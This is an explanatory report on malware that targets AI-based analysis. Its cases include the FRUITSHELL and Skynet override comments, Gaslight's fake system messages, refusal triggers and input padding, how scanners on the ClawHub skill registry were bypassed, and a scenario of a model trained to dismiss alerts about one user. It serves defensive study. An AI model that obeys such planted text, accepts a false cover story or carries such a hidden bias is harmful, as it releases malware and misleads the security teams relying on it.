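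Kaspersky's experiment with deliberate false detections suggested that wrong labels can also spread between companies. Many research datasets combine the verdicts of several engines on the assumption that agreement makes a label more reliable, so a copied mistake would count several times.

When antivirus companies copy each other's verdicts, false alarms probably spread more easily than missed malware, because a benign verdict usually leaves no detection to copy. But a dataset may treat files with no detections as benign, so missed malware can still enter it with the wrong label. Language models that follow the antivirus results, as G DATA's mostly did, may also repeat an error that the engines had already copied from one another.

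The same kind of hidden damage could affect a language model that sorts alerts. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a scenario in which a security team chooses a model for its good benchmark results, unaware that someone has trained it to dismiss alerts about a user called Alice. The benchmarks would not reveal the problem unless they included such alerts. The researchers built in the bias deliberately, so the scenario is not evidence that false malware reports could produce it.

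### What a test of the whole chain would measure

None of these experiments follows an altered file through a false report to a damaged classifier, and no other published experiment appears to do so. Choi and colleagues stopped at the report, while Košťál and Jureček started with labels that were already wrong. Their results can't be multiplied to estimate the effect of the whole attack, because a language model may misjudge different files from the ones that most affect a classifier.

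A full test would begin with two versions of the same malware, one ordinary and one with a cover story. A language model would report on both, and the researchers would use its verdicts to train several classifiers that differed only in their malware examples:

| Malware examples in the training set | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary files with the model's labels | The effect of the model's usual mistakes |
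| Cover-story files with the model's labels | The effect of the whole attack |
| Cover-story files with correct labels | Whether the labels or the altered files cause the damage |
| Ordinary files with as many wrong labels, chosen at random | Whether the attack does more harm than random errors |

The researchers would then count how much new malware each classifier missed at the same false-alarm rate. They would need separate counts for files with cover stories, ordinary files from the same families and unrelated malware. More misses among the ordinary files would be the most worrying result, because the damage would have spread to malware with no misleading text.

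Researchers would have to repeat the training to measure how quickly reviewers correct wrong labels and how often the classifier creates new ones. These two rates determine whether errors level off in the retraining recurrence. Researchers would also need several runs without an attack, since training can go wrong by itself. Canale used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to improve a small alert-sorting model, with no poisoned labels. The share of alerts about unfamiliar attacks that the model closed rose in all six runs, from 36% before training to between 43% and 86% after.

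A test of a case store or an agent would compare decisions made with a true report and with a false one, then repeat both with the original file available. It would count malicious files released, alerts closed and attacks that raised no alert. Quality scores could help explain those results but could not replace them.

The test should also continue after someone discovers the false report. Researchers could adapt the design of *MemSecBench* (2026), which tracks a harmful rule as an agent saves it to long-term memory and later carries out a task whose instructions don't mention the rule. The agent must then find and remove the rule without deleting its useful memories. In a malware pipeline, researchers could correct the report and check which copies of the old verdict remain. Even if they found every copy, a classifier already trained on the false label would keep what it had learned until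 the next retraining.

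## Malware found in use that addresses AI analysts

Malware authors have been writing text to mislead AI analysts since about January 2025, at first to get a benign verdict and later also to make the analysis stop. Security companies have found such text in a worm that spread through software registries and in malware they link to North Korea and Russia. They have not shown that the text got any of these files past a named security product.

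### The first attempts, in 2025

The earliest known example is FRUITSHELL, a short PowerShell script that connects a victim's computer to an attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on it. Fetterman (2026) describes it in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a survey for Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group. The script begins with a two-line comment for language models, which falsely claims that the file is a harmless arithmetic program and needs no analysis. PowerShell ignores comments, so this one can affect only a person or model reading the file.

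Google's threat researchers found FRUITSHELL in active use. According to Expert Insights' *New AI-Enabled Malware Adapts Its Behavior Mid-Attack*, they described the script as publicly available and said its comment was an attempt to evade detection by language models. Because anyone can obtain the script, its use doesn't point to a particular group.

FRUITSHELL's comment is a crude cover story because it doesn't explain why an arithmetic program would open a network connection. In the pilot tests by Choi and colleagues, text that contradicted the rest of the file made the model more likely to treat the file as suspicious.

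The second example, a Windows program that its author seems to have named Skynet, relied on a direct order. Someone in the Netherlands uploaded it anonymously to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text in the program instructing any model that read it to drop its instructions, take on a different task and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which both ignored the order and continued the analysis.

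Skynet may never have been meant for real victims. It looked for private login keys but only printed what it found to the screen, and it set up resources that it never used. Check Point Research thought it might be a test or an isolated component, and could only guess why its author had included the instruction to AI analysts. Check Point's *AI Evasion* called Skynet the first documented case of malware with text meant to mislead AI detection. FRUITSHELL appears to be a few months older, but Google described it later.

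### A worm in Python packages

In June 2026, attackers published infected versions of scientific software on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, in a campaign that became known as Hades. When a developer imported one of the packages, it downloaded Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, and used it to start a program that stole passwords and access keys. The program could then use these to infect and publish more packages.

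StepSecurity (2026) found the program in seven packages and attributed it to Miasma, an actor it had already connected with attacks on npm, the main JavaScript registry. It based the attribution on similarities in how the malware stole credentials, copied itself and sent data out. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* also notes a resemblance to malware from a group called TeamPCP. These similarities are weaker evidence because code from Shai-Hulud, a related worm, had leaked. According to SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), the leaked code contained a special string meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from analysing it.

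The Hades JavaScript file begins with text aimed at AI scanners, followed by the scrambled malicious code. StepSecurity describes the text as an order to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. The security company Socket, quoted by Schneier on Security, describes fake system instructions together with material that would trigger an AI provider's content rules. According to Socket, the text could make a model refuse, confuse it, or lead it to give a verdict before reaching the malware. The two companies may be describing the same text or different versions. Either way, the attackers could benefit both from a model that followed the instructions and from one that refused to analyze the file.

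Neither StepSecurity nor Socket showed that the text had fooled a working scanner. Socket noted that ordinary detection rules and code analysis still worked. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that the company quarantined six packages within 30 minutes of publication, and calls the use of Bun an immediate red flag in Python software. But this is weak evidence of how a scanner that relied mainly on a language model would perform. The only public hint was an anecdote in Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, in which a user on X gave the file to Anthropic's Fable model and the chat paused. The article calls this unscientific.

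According to SecurityWeek, the wave of 8 June affected at least 29 packages, and researchers identified 471 malicious artifacts across the affected npm and PyPI packages. These totals cover several versions of the malware, not all of which necessarily contained text for AI scanners, so they don't measure how often attackers tried to influence a report.

Hades could also produce genuine evidence that appeared to support its false claims. Many registries accept signed records showing which build system produced a package. When the malware ran inside an organisation's own build system, it could obtain valid records for the infected packages, so a scanner that checked only whether the records were valid would have found nothing wrong. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* notes that the wider campaign undermined trust in these records without breaking their cryptography.

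### Fake failures in a Mac backdoor

SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, analysed a Mac backdoor uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026 and named it macOS.Gaslight. The backdoor takes commands through Telegram and can collect browser data, command histories and a copy of the file where macOS stores passwords.

SentinelLABS attributes the malware with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. Apple's built-in malware scanner detects the file under a family of rules that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean malware, and a related sample matches a second such family.

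Gaslight contains 38 fake system messages. They report expired credentials, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some warn of security problems in the analysis itself. They imitate the format that analysis software uses to pass material to a model. If the model takes them for messages from its own system, it may conclude that it can't continue. SentinelLABS believes Gaslight's developers wanted AI agents to abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse it.

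An agent that works in many steps sometimes receives real messages like these, and stopping when the disk is full would be sensible. The tactic therefore seems better suited to agents such as Project Ire than to Code Insight, which calls the model only once and has no long session to abandon. The messages could still cause the model to write an incomplete report.

SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on a model. No static engine on VirusTotal detected Gaslight as of 23 June, a month after its upload, but the messages probably don't explain that, because they target language models. Apple's rule matched only that exact file, so a slightly changed copy would have escaped it too.

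### A refusal trigger aimed at Ukraine

In September 2026, ESET described a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to deliver further malware. A comment in the script contained the kind of request that AI models routinely decline. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and concluded that the group wanted an AI scanner to stop before it reached the malicious code.

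This is better evidence of real use than Skynet, because a known group included the text in an attack on an actual target. ESET thinks UAC-0099 added the text in case the target's defences included an AI system. In other recent attacks, the group had checked for conventional analysis tools. But it may not have known what software this target used, since adding a comment takes almost no effort. ESET doesn't report that the comment stopped any scanner.

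ESET also mentions an npm package whose main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to fill the model's input and leave no room for the code. The model could then produce a report that looks complete but covers only the harmless part of the file.

### Why no report can be enough

Developers train models to resist instructions from strangers that conflict with the operator's, such as text in malware that orders a model to change its verdict. Skynet's order failed on both models tested, and the direct orders that Choi and colleagues tried changed none of 35 verdicts to benign. A refusal trigger works by invoking a safety rule that the model or its provider is supposed to apply, so the model doesn't have to believe anything false about the malware.

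JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* reports how several models responded to malware containing a refusal trigger. Every Claude set-up blocked the analysis. Gemini blocked it through the API but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted prompt and the hidden code.

In the blocked cases, the model had started to describe the suspicious code and the planted prompt when a guardrail erased its answer and replaced it with a refusal. The same guardrail would have blocked a model better at finding malware. JFrog's results show that this kind of text can prevent a report, although a finished security product might retry with another model or have different safeguards.

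A company that chose a model only for its resistance to false benign verdicts could end up with one that is easier to stop with refusal triggers. Claude Opus 4.7 never gave a benign verdict in the cover-story experiment and had the fewest downgrades on Windows files, but every Claude set-up in JFrog's test refused to finish. The tests may have used different versions of Claude. In the worked example, false benign reports caused a gate that relied only on the report to release 40 of the 100 malicious files. If refusal triggers instead stopped the analysis of all 100 files and the gate failed open, it would release all of them.

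If a pipeline holds every file that receives no report, the benefit to the attacker depends on whether the malware is already running. When a registry holds back a package until someone has examined it, the attacker gains little and the analyst loses some time. When the malware is already running on an employee's computer, each hour of delay helps the attacker. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (2026) makes this point about security teams that use AI agents. A refusal can slow or halt an investigation, and handing the case to a person takes time.

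Cisco Talos argues that security teams, rather than AI providers, should therefore control these safeguards. That would help defenders analyse malware, but providers would need a way to tell defenders from attackers, who could ask for the same control.

Malware authors still use the older tactics as well as refusal triggers and fake failures. Hades included a direct order in June 2026, a year after Skynet's failed, and other malware authors continued to copy FRUITSHELL's comment.

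### What Cisco Talos found in 84 samples

Talos searches for this malware with CAIRN, a toolkit described in *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026). It uses information that other systems have already extracted from files, including strings, sandbox behaviour and antivirus labels, so its users don't have to download or run the malware. Up to 24 filters search for different traces of AI, including one for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. Detection rules then separate files that only contain such traces from those that combine them in suspicious ways or match a known malware family.

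The October 2026 survey covers 84 samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026. They belong to four families that Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Talos includes malware in this category if it contains natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis.

In the 15 months after someone first uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Talos found its comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None was a version of FRUITSHELL. They ranged from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL.

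The copying shows that several malware authors thought the comment worth including, but it is much weaker evidence that the comment worked. An attacker who read each report and improved the text, as the attacking model did in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's experiment, would probably have changed the wording. These authors may have copied the comment only as a precaution, since doing so took little effort.

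Fetterman also reports that in Talos's own tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, and describes the impact as inconsistent. The collection as a whole was less effective, since this figure covers only the best techniques. An outcome in the attacker's favour is also a looser measure than a benign verdict, so 35% can't be used as *p* in the escape formulas or compared directly with the strict rates for cover stories. The figure could change greatly with the choice of models, as it did for cover stories.

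Whether repeated attempts help the attacker also depends on how the successful runs were spread across files. An overall success rate of 35% could mean that the technique has a 35% chance of working each time on every file, in which case submitting the same file again helps, or that it always works on 35% of files and never on the rest, in which case resubmitting gains nothing.

Testing the text on models is also not enough to establish whether an attack works. The description of *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, a Beers with Talos episode about CAIRN, distinguishes putting AI into malware from establishing whether it works, which takes "rather more investigation".

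### Readable text that looks ordinary

Fetterman argues that defenders have a lasting advantage, because text meant for a language model must be readable and can therefore always be detected. This is mostly right for direct orders. A legitimate program has almost no reason to tell an AI scanner what to conclude, so such an order is good evidence of malice.

A simple search for suspicious phrases may miss hidden instructions. Skynet's code assembled its instruction in memory, so a tool that extracted only stored strings might have missed it, though a model reading the decompiled code could still have understood it. The malicious AI-agent skill that VirusTotal described in October 2026 hid an instruction in invisible characters. Software can be written to detect both methods.

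Cover stories are a more serious problem for the argument. Choi and colleagues used a security-product story that was readable, but real security products contain similar text. A filter for text addressed to AI systems would not match the story, which also falls outside Talos's definition because it contains no instructions.

Even if a broader filter caught every cover story, it would also flag legitimate software. If a company receives 9,900 clean files a day and 2% of them describe security functions, the filter would flag 198 clean files a day. The company could narrow the search to text that defends the program's behaviour to reverse engineers, which Claude often found suspicious in the cover-story experiment. But an attacker could leave out the defensive passages and keep the ordinary product description.

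Fetterman recommends building analysis tools to always treat text from a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. This would stop Skynet's order from working, and it might stop Gaslight's fake messages if the tool reliably marked them as part of the file. It would not stop a cover story, because the attacker wants the model to treat that text as evidence. The model would also need some basis for rejecting the story as false.

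### Successful attacks would be harder to find

The known samples show that some malware authors expect AI systems to read their files, and that text written for those systems has spread among unrelated attackers. They are weak evidence of how common the practice is. Talos found 84 samples from a period in which VirusTotal, at its usual volume, would have received roughly a billion files. Talos searched for particular traces, so it may have missed other attempts. Some known samples may also be experiments, as Skynet probably was.

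Researchers are more likely to find clumsy attempts. A direct order to the model is easy to search for, and if the model refuses to write a report, its absence is obvious. A convincing cover story would lead the model to report the file as benign, and the file would leave the queue without anyone reading its text. Even if other tools later identified it as malware, an analyst might mistake the cover story for ordinary text copied from a real product. The failures found so far therefore can't show that all such attacks fail, though this bias isn't evidence that many have succeeded.

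VirusTotal may have the records needed to look for malware that has successfully misled AI analysts. Researchers could select files that Code Insight called harmless but that later turned out to be malicious, then check whether they contained false explanations more often than malware that Code Insight identified correctly. To confirm that the false explanations caused the mistakes, researchers could remove them from copies of the files and rerun the analysis. This method would miss malware that nobody ever identified.

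Measuring the damage would also require records from the companies and registries that used the reports, showing which files they released, which alerts they closed and whether they would have acted differently without the false report. No published account of these samples includes this information.

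## A deployed case: automatic approval of packages on ClawHub

ClawHub distributes add-ons, called skills, for the AI agent OpenClaw. In February 2026 it began approving new skills automatically whenever VirusTotal's language model judged them benign. OpenClaw's developers have published the approval rule and a large set of scan results. Three security companies have tested the registry or searched it for malware, and each found harmful skills that the checks had not stopped. None of them measured the resulting damage, but their work covers a step that the laboratory experiments left out, in which software acts on the model's verdict.

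### What a skill can do

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computer or server. According to CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*, it can read local files, run commands, call online services and take instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram. A skill lets the agent do a new task. Every skill contains an instruction file, SKILL.md, and some also include scripts or reference material. The agent loads the full instructions when a skill's description seems relevant to the current task. Unless the user has set up isolation, the skill may have the same access to files and accounts as the agent.

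Attackers began using ClawHub soon after it opened. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, a count that later rose to 824 as the registry grew. Many belonged to a campaign called ClawHavoc. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, a typical skill from this early wave listed a fake installation step that downloaded a password stealer.

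### The approval rule of February 2026

OpenClaw responded by sending every new skill through VirusTotal:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive, adds a record of the publisher and the version history, and computes the archive's hash.
2. It looks up the hash at VirusTotal and uses any existing Code Insight verdict.
3. If there is no verdict, ClawHub uploads the archive, and Code Insight analyses the whole package, starting with SKILL.md.
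4. ClawHub approves the skill if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious.
5. ClawHub scans every active skill again each day.

The archive always uses the same compression settings and timestamps, so packing the same files twice gives the same hash. The archive also identifies the publisher, so a copy under another account should get a different hash and a fresh analysis. This limits the reuse of a saved verdict, but it also lets a publisher resubmit a rejected skill from a new account and have it analyzed again.

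ClawHub kept skills rated suspicious available with a warning, so an attacker needed only a verdict below malicious to keep a skill available. In the cover-story experiment, GPT-5.5 Pro rated most of the Windows programs suspicious, a verdict that would have kept a skill on ClawHub.

In its announcement, OpenClaw called scanning "not a silver bullet" and warned users that a carefully written prompt injection would not appear in a threat database and that a clean scan did not make a skill safe. It advised them to check the permissions a skill requested and to start with publishers they trusted. However, a benign verdict was enough for ClawHub's software to approve a skill without human review.

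### A suspicious verdict that produced no warning

By March 2026, ClawHub had added a set of fixed detection rules and its own language-model review. CertiK examined how ClawHub combined the results and then tried installing three skills. Two were already public, and CertiK had written the third, a web-search tool with a hidden flaw that let a remote server supply code for the agent to run.

| Skill | VirusTotal | ClawHub's own review | At installation |
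|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK's test skill | Pending | Suspicious | No meaningful warning |
| self-improving-agent | Benign | Benign | No warning |
| clawpay-escrow | Suspicious | Benign | Warning, and the user had to confirm |

VirusTotal's analysis sometimes took hours or days. In the meantime, ClawHub published a skill unless something had explicitly identified it as malware, so users could install it as easily as one that had passed. CertiK installed its test skill, asked the agent to use it, and ran a command on the host computer. The command only opened a calculator, but a different command could have done anything the agent was allowed to do.

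ClawHub's model had correctly classified the test skill as suspicious. The error was in the software that then decided whether to show a warning, so a better model would not have helped. The pending scan may not have been the only cause. CertiK also saw inconsistent warnings when VirusTotal had finished its scan and rated a skill benign but ClawHub's review rated it suspicious. With only three skills, the test can't separate the two faults.

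CertiK also read the instructions that ClawHub gave its model. They described the model as "not a malware classifier" but "an incoherence detector", which should check whether a skill's behaviour matched its stated purpose. This check is sensible for powerful tools, since a backup program needs access to files and a calendar program doesn't need passwords. But an attacker can pass it with a good cover story, because the attacker writes the stated purpose as well as the harmful code.

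### Content the scanners did not read

Trail of Bits, a security research company, tested several skill scanners and published the results in June 2026 as *The sorry state of skill distribution*. The company reports that its first attempt got an openly malicious skill past both of ClawHub's checks, Code Insight and a review by GPT-5.5. ClawHub sent GPT-5.5 only part of the file, which didn't include the malicious content. Code Insight also missed it, apparently because the file's layout confused the model.

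A stronger model would not have fixed ClawHub's own check, because the check did not give the model all of the package's text. The resulting report could still look complete.

Trail of Bits built four skills. Three took less than an hour to devise and write, and the fourth took a few hours. Besides ClawHub, the company tested Cisco's skill scanner and the three scanners used by skills.sh, a rival marketplace run by Vercel. Some of the skills put harmful behaviour in file types that the scanners ignored or could not interpret. ClawHub was less exposed to this because it accepted only certain file types.

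The fourth skill redirected the user's programming tools to a software source that an attacker could control, and described the change as routine company configuration. Cisco's scanner, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged the address but rated it low severity. The main risk it identified was that sharing the skill would reveal details of a private company network, an assessment that took the cover story as true. The scanner declared the skill safe, as did those on skills.sh.

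A legitimate skill can need the same kind of explanation. Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office files include a script that makes another program load extra code, which Trail of Bits considered about as suspicious as a skill could get. The script includes an explanation that some isolated environments require this. Sonnet 4.6 accepted that explanation too and rated the issue low. A scanner that rejected such explanations would probably flag many legitimate skills.

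These tests show that the bypasses were possible and took little effort, but not how often a typical attack succeeds. Trail of Bits chose the skills it tested and could revise them against scanners that did not change in response, though only the cover story needed such revision. The company did not report a success rate, and it tested the cover story on the other scanners, not on ClawHub.

### Malicious skills that stayed online

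Unit 42 looked for real malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the new checks had started, and found five that the registry had not blocked. Two posed as trading assistants for Mac users and installed a password stealer. They used the same kind of fake installation step as the early campaigns, with a new server and different malware. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other.

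Another skill contained a file so large that many scanners would skip it, although the harmful command was at the beginning. JFrog had publicly described this skill in March, and it contacted a server already known from earlier attacks. In mid-May, VirusTotal still rated it clean, and users could still download it. Daily rescans had evidently not corrected the verdict. Unit 42 lists ClawHub's own review as unfinished in its text, but its screenshot of the audit page shows a pass.

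The remaining two skills made money through the agent's actions. One had agents pool cryptocurrency to push up the price of a token that its operator had already bought. The other offered financial advice but sent users to products through links that paid its publisher. It fetched its product list from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could change its recommendations without changing any file on ClawHub. The skill's hash would stay the same, and so would any report based only on its files.

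Only one of the five, the oversized file, was clearly an attempt to interfere with scanning. The others may have been ordinary misses, like those in trials without an attacker. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its findings don't give a miss rate. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

Other marketplaces have had similar failures. *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn) describes a campaign that began in July 2026 with fake copies of popular skills. One was still listed on skills.sh in November after passing three scans. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company AIR got a skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and says it reached 26,000 agents. AIR's skill was harmless, so its test is better evidence of how far an approved skill can spread than of how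 often scanners miss malware.

### Models that can overrule other scanners

Cisco's skill scanner has one engine that searches for known patterns, others that trace how data and commands move through the code, and a language model that reads the skill. A second language model, the "meta-analyzer", can then review the findings and remove duplicates and false positives.

This saves people from reading the same warning several times, but it also lets the second model wrongly dismiss correct findings that it did not produce. Adding more engines won't help, because the second model can dismiss their findings too. In the worked example, a similar rule let through more malware than the other detector would have alone. Trail of Bits did not report a case in which Cisco's second model removed a correct finding, so the danger here is an inference from the design.

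ClawHub adopted a related design in June 2026. OpenClaw described a system called ClawScan, in which an AI agent receives the results of three scanners, along with the skill's origin and history, and gives the final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. A benign verdict from Code Insight, which had been enough for approval in February, no longer decided the outcome.

The three scanners look for different things. VirusTotal supplies antivirus results and checks web addresses. ClawHub's static analysis searches for risky patterns, such as code that reads passwords or runs unexpected commands. SkillSpector, from NVIDIA, uses fixed rules and a language model to find hidden instructions, excessive permissions, and behaviour that doesn't match the description.

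OpenClaw has a good practical reason for letting a model weigh these results. In the data that Koc and colleagues published, at least one scanner flagged 35,600 of 67,453 skills, or 53%. If a single flag were enough to block a skill, ClawHub would have to remove more than half its catalogue. Many of the flags came from SkillSpector, which warns about capabilities that may be acceptable when the publisher discloses them. One skill that saved meeting notes to the user's computer received the maximum SkillSpector risk score of 100 but a clean final verdict, because its publisher had disclosed what it did.

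In the same data, the final model gave a clean verdict to 35% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, 31% of those that static analysis flagged and 41% of those that SkillSpector flagged. It also called 5,333 skills suspicious and 50 malicious when no scanner had flagged them. Many of these decisions may have been right. But a cover story that misled the final model could make it overrule a correct warning from any of the three scanners.

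### How three scanners judged 67,453 skills

The ClawHub Security Signals dataset records the latest public version of each skill as of 31 May 2026. The final verdict was clean for 41,743 skills, suspicious for 25,504 and malicious for 206. To measure how often the scanners agreed, Koc and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA counted a suspicious or malicious result as a flag and a clean, missing, outdated or failed result as no flag.

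The overlap between two scanners is the number of skills that both flagged divided by the number that at least one of them flagged. No pair had an overlap above 10.4%. Only 468 skills had flags from all three scanners, and 82% of the flagged skills had a flag from just one.

These numbers make the scanners look more at odds than they are. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, while static analysis flagged only 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill on the shorter list, their overlap could not have been higher than 13.5%. Comparing each pair's shared flags with its shorter list gives a different picture:

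| Scanners | Skills both flagged | Overlap as Koc and colleagues measured it | Share of the shorter list that both flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 6.5% | 13% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 63% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 79% |

SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills, so by chance it would flag about 49% of the skills on either shorter list. It flagged 63% and 79%, which is not far enough above chance to suggest that the scanners detect the same thing. VirusTotal and static analysis overlapped much less, but still on more than the roughly 340 skills expected by chance.

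*Context Matters* (2026), a separate study of ClawHub and skills.sh, also found low agreement between scanners. The overlap was often lopsided, in that one scanner might flag most of the skills on another's list while the other flagged a much smaller share of the first's. Of the skills compared on skills.sh, 1,629 were flagged by exactly two scanners and only 33 by all five.

### What disagreement says about accuracy

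ClawHub's scanners can disagree and both be right, because they check for different things. For example, a skill might contain no known malware but request far more access than it needs. SkillSpector would be right to flag that skill, even though the antivirus engines correctly found no malware in it.

Low overlap doesn't show that the scanners catch more threats together, either. Two scanners that each flag 100 skills, with none in common, may have found 200 malicious skills or raised 200 false alarms. Overlap also can't be used to estimate how many of the 31,853 skills that no scanner flagged are malicious.

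The final verdicts can't supply the missing answers, because they are automated too. GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them after reading the scanners' results. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills with a malicious verdict and SkillSpector only 7%, but GPT-5.5 may have given more weight to antivirus results, so these figures don't reliably measure how well each scanner finds malicious skills. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so its agreement with the final verdict may partly be due to the two models judging skills in similar ways. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and ask others not to treat the labels as ground truth.

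Some labels also reflect policy. One skill that ClawHub labeled malicious helped agents get past tests meant to keep bots off websites. The registry may have good reason to refuse it, but it doesn't necessarily harm the person who installs it. A Roku remote control from a known OpenClaw maintainer was labeled suspicious because it could accept commands through channels that its description didn't make clear.

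The dataset could spread model errors to other systems. Koc and colleagues suggest using it to develop new models for sorting risky skills, and propose adding human labels later. Until then, a classifier trained on the verdicts would learn GPT-5.5's mistakes, including any that an attacker had caused. The documentation for OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), an open-source release of the scanning software, also offers the dataset as a benchmark, on which a scanner could score well by repeating GPT-5.5's errors.

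That documentation cites the dataset paper as evidence that several scanners with a judge work better than any single scanner. The paper does not establish this. It shows that scanners flag different skills, but it has no independent labels for comparing the combined system's accuracy with that of its parts.

Studies that labelled skills independently of the scanners found that the scanners missed many malicious ones. *After the Party* (2026) followed ClawHub from March to July 2026 and compared scanner results with an adjudicated reference set. Recall ranged from 22% to 61% across scanners, and the study concluded that no scanner or majority vote could replace careful labelling. In the Security Signals data, a rule requiring at least two of the three scanners to flag a skill would have cleared all 29,153 skills that only one had flagged.

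*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) used a much smaller test, with 13 malicious skills and 22 benign ones. ClawScan caught four of the malicious skills, VirusTotal caught one, and a language model given a few examples caught ten. ClawScan wrongly flagged one benign skill, and the other two each flagged two. With so few malicious skills, the exact rates mean little, and ClawScan has changed since the test.

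*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports much better results on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark of 5,520 cases that it introduced. Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, found nearly all the malicious cases when it used the strongest models. The different test sets may explain the gap. High recall on a fixed collection is also weak evidence that a scanner would stop an attacker who can keep changing a skill until it passes, as Trail of Bits did.

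### More layers or more trusted publishers

Trail of Bits concluded that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills, and that companies should not "outsource that judgment to an automated tool". It recommends that companies keep private collections of reviewed skills, fix their versions, and control who can add or update them. On this view, trust should come mainly from knowing who wrote a skill and who checked it, because no scanner can determine for certain what a skill's instructions will do in every setting.

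OpenClaw and its partners at NVIDIA argue for more layers of checks. Antivirus engines can recognise known malware, static rules can find dangerous code, and a language model can compare a skill's instructions with its stated purpose. Koc and colleagues would add sandbox tests that run a skill and watch what it does, though they consider this expensive for a whole registry. They too argue that no single scanner should decide whether to allow a skill.

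Both sides accept that malicious skills will sometimes pass, so they disagree mainly about what a pass should permit. Layered checks can remove a lot of crude malware from a public registry, and someone trying a skill on an isolated computer with no private files may need little more. Trail of Bits has the stronger case when a skill will have access to a company's passwords, because one miss could expose them and the attacker can test many versions. But its alternative takes more work, and a trusted publisher can still make a mistake or lose control of an account.

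### What ClawHub has changed

ClawHub has addressed part of the problem CertiK found. According to ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, new uploads now stay pending until the registry's own language-model review is complete. The static rules can block a skill immediately, and a malicious result from them also hides the publisher's other skills. Code Insight's verdicts no longer hide a skill by themselves. Both its false benign verdicts and its correct malicious ones therefore have less influence than they had in February.

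VirusTotal's public role has shrunk further. One version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists it as supporting evidence that does not replace ClawHub's own analysis. A newer version leaves it out of the public audit and lists SkillSpector, Tencent's scanner and ClawHub's risk analysis. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), a November study, likewise lists SkillSpector, Tencent's scanner and ClawHub's own static engine. VirusTotal may still contribute without being listed.

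The newer page also describes stricter rules for files that a scanner can't inspect. Tencent's scanner can't read compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes the problem. Trail of Bits had used such a file to get past other scanners. ClawHub also requires ClawScan's final model to return a receipt identifying the files it inspected, and rejects the result if the receipt doesn't match its records. This should catch a model that never opened a required file, but it probably can't show that the model read the whole file or understood it.

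Missing reports remain a practical problem even without an attacker. ClawHub now shows "Pending" and "Error" as separate statuses instead of treating them as passes. Its documentation describes tests meant to investigate timeouts in the live system, including a timeout on a skill whose instruction file was under eight kilobytes.

In another change, publishers can attach a note that explains unusual behaviour, such as a need for network access or credentials, and ClawScan considers it in its review. The note can prevent false alarms, but an attacker can also use it to submit a false explanation. OpenClaw has not published a test of how often a false note changes the verdict.

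The open-source release involves a similar trade-off. In July, OpenClaw included in the release a configuration that it said matched the live system, consisting of SkillSpector, the static rules, GPT-5.5 and ClawHub's instructions to the model. Researchers can use it to reproduce the system's mistakes and propose fixes, but attackers can also use it to test skills privately.

It is harder to tell whether ClawHub has fixed the fault that let Trail of Bits through. Trail of Bits described two checks, not the three-scanner system announced in June, so it probably tested the older design. Under its *Security* policy, OpenClaw discloses faults in the hosted service only if there is evidence that they affected users or if users need to act. The lack of an announcement therefore doesn't show that the fault remains.

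## Defences where the report is written: separating the file's claims from checked facts

ClawHub's publisher notes illustrate a problem for any system that analyses files with a language model. The model needs some idea of what a program is for, but the person who explains it may be lying. Designers can warn the model about this, check the file's claims with ordinary software, filter out planted instructions, or limit what the model can pass on. Only the warning has a published test against cover stories in malware, in which it prevented about half of the false benign verdicts.

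### Warning the model

Choi and colleagues added a warning to Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions that an attacker controls the file's strings, section names and metadata, and that any claim the file makes about itself needs verification. The warning did not mention cover stories, so it was not tailored to the attack.

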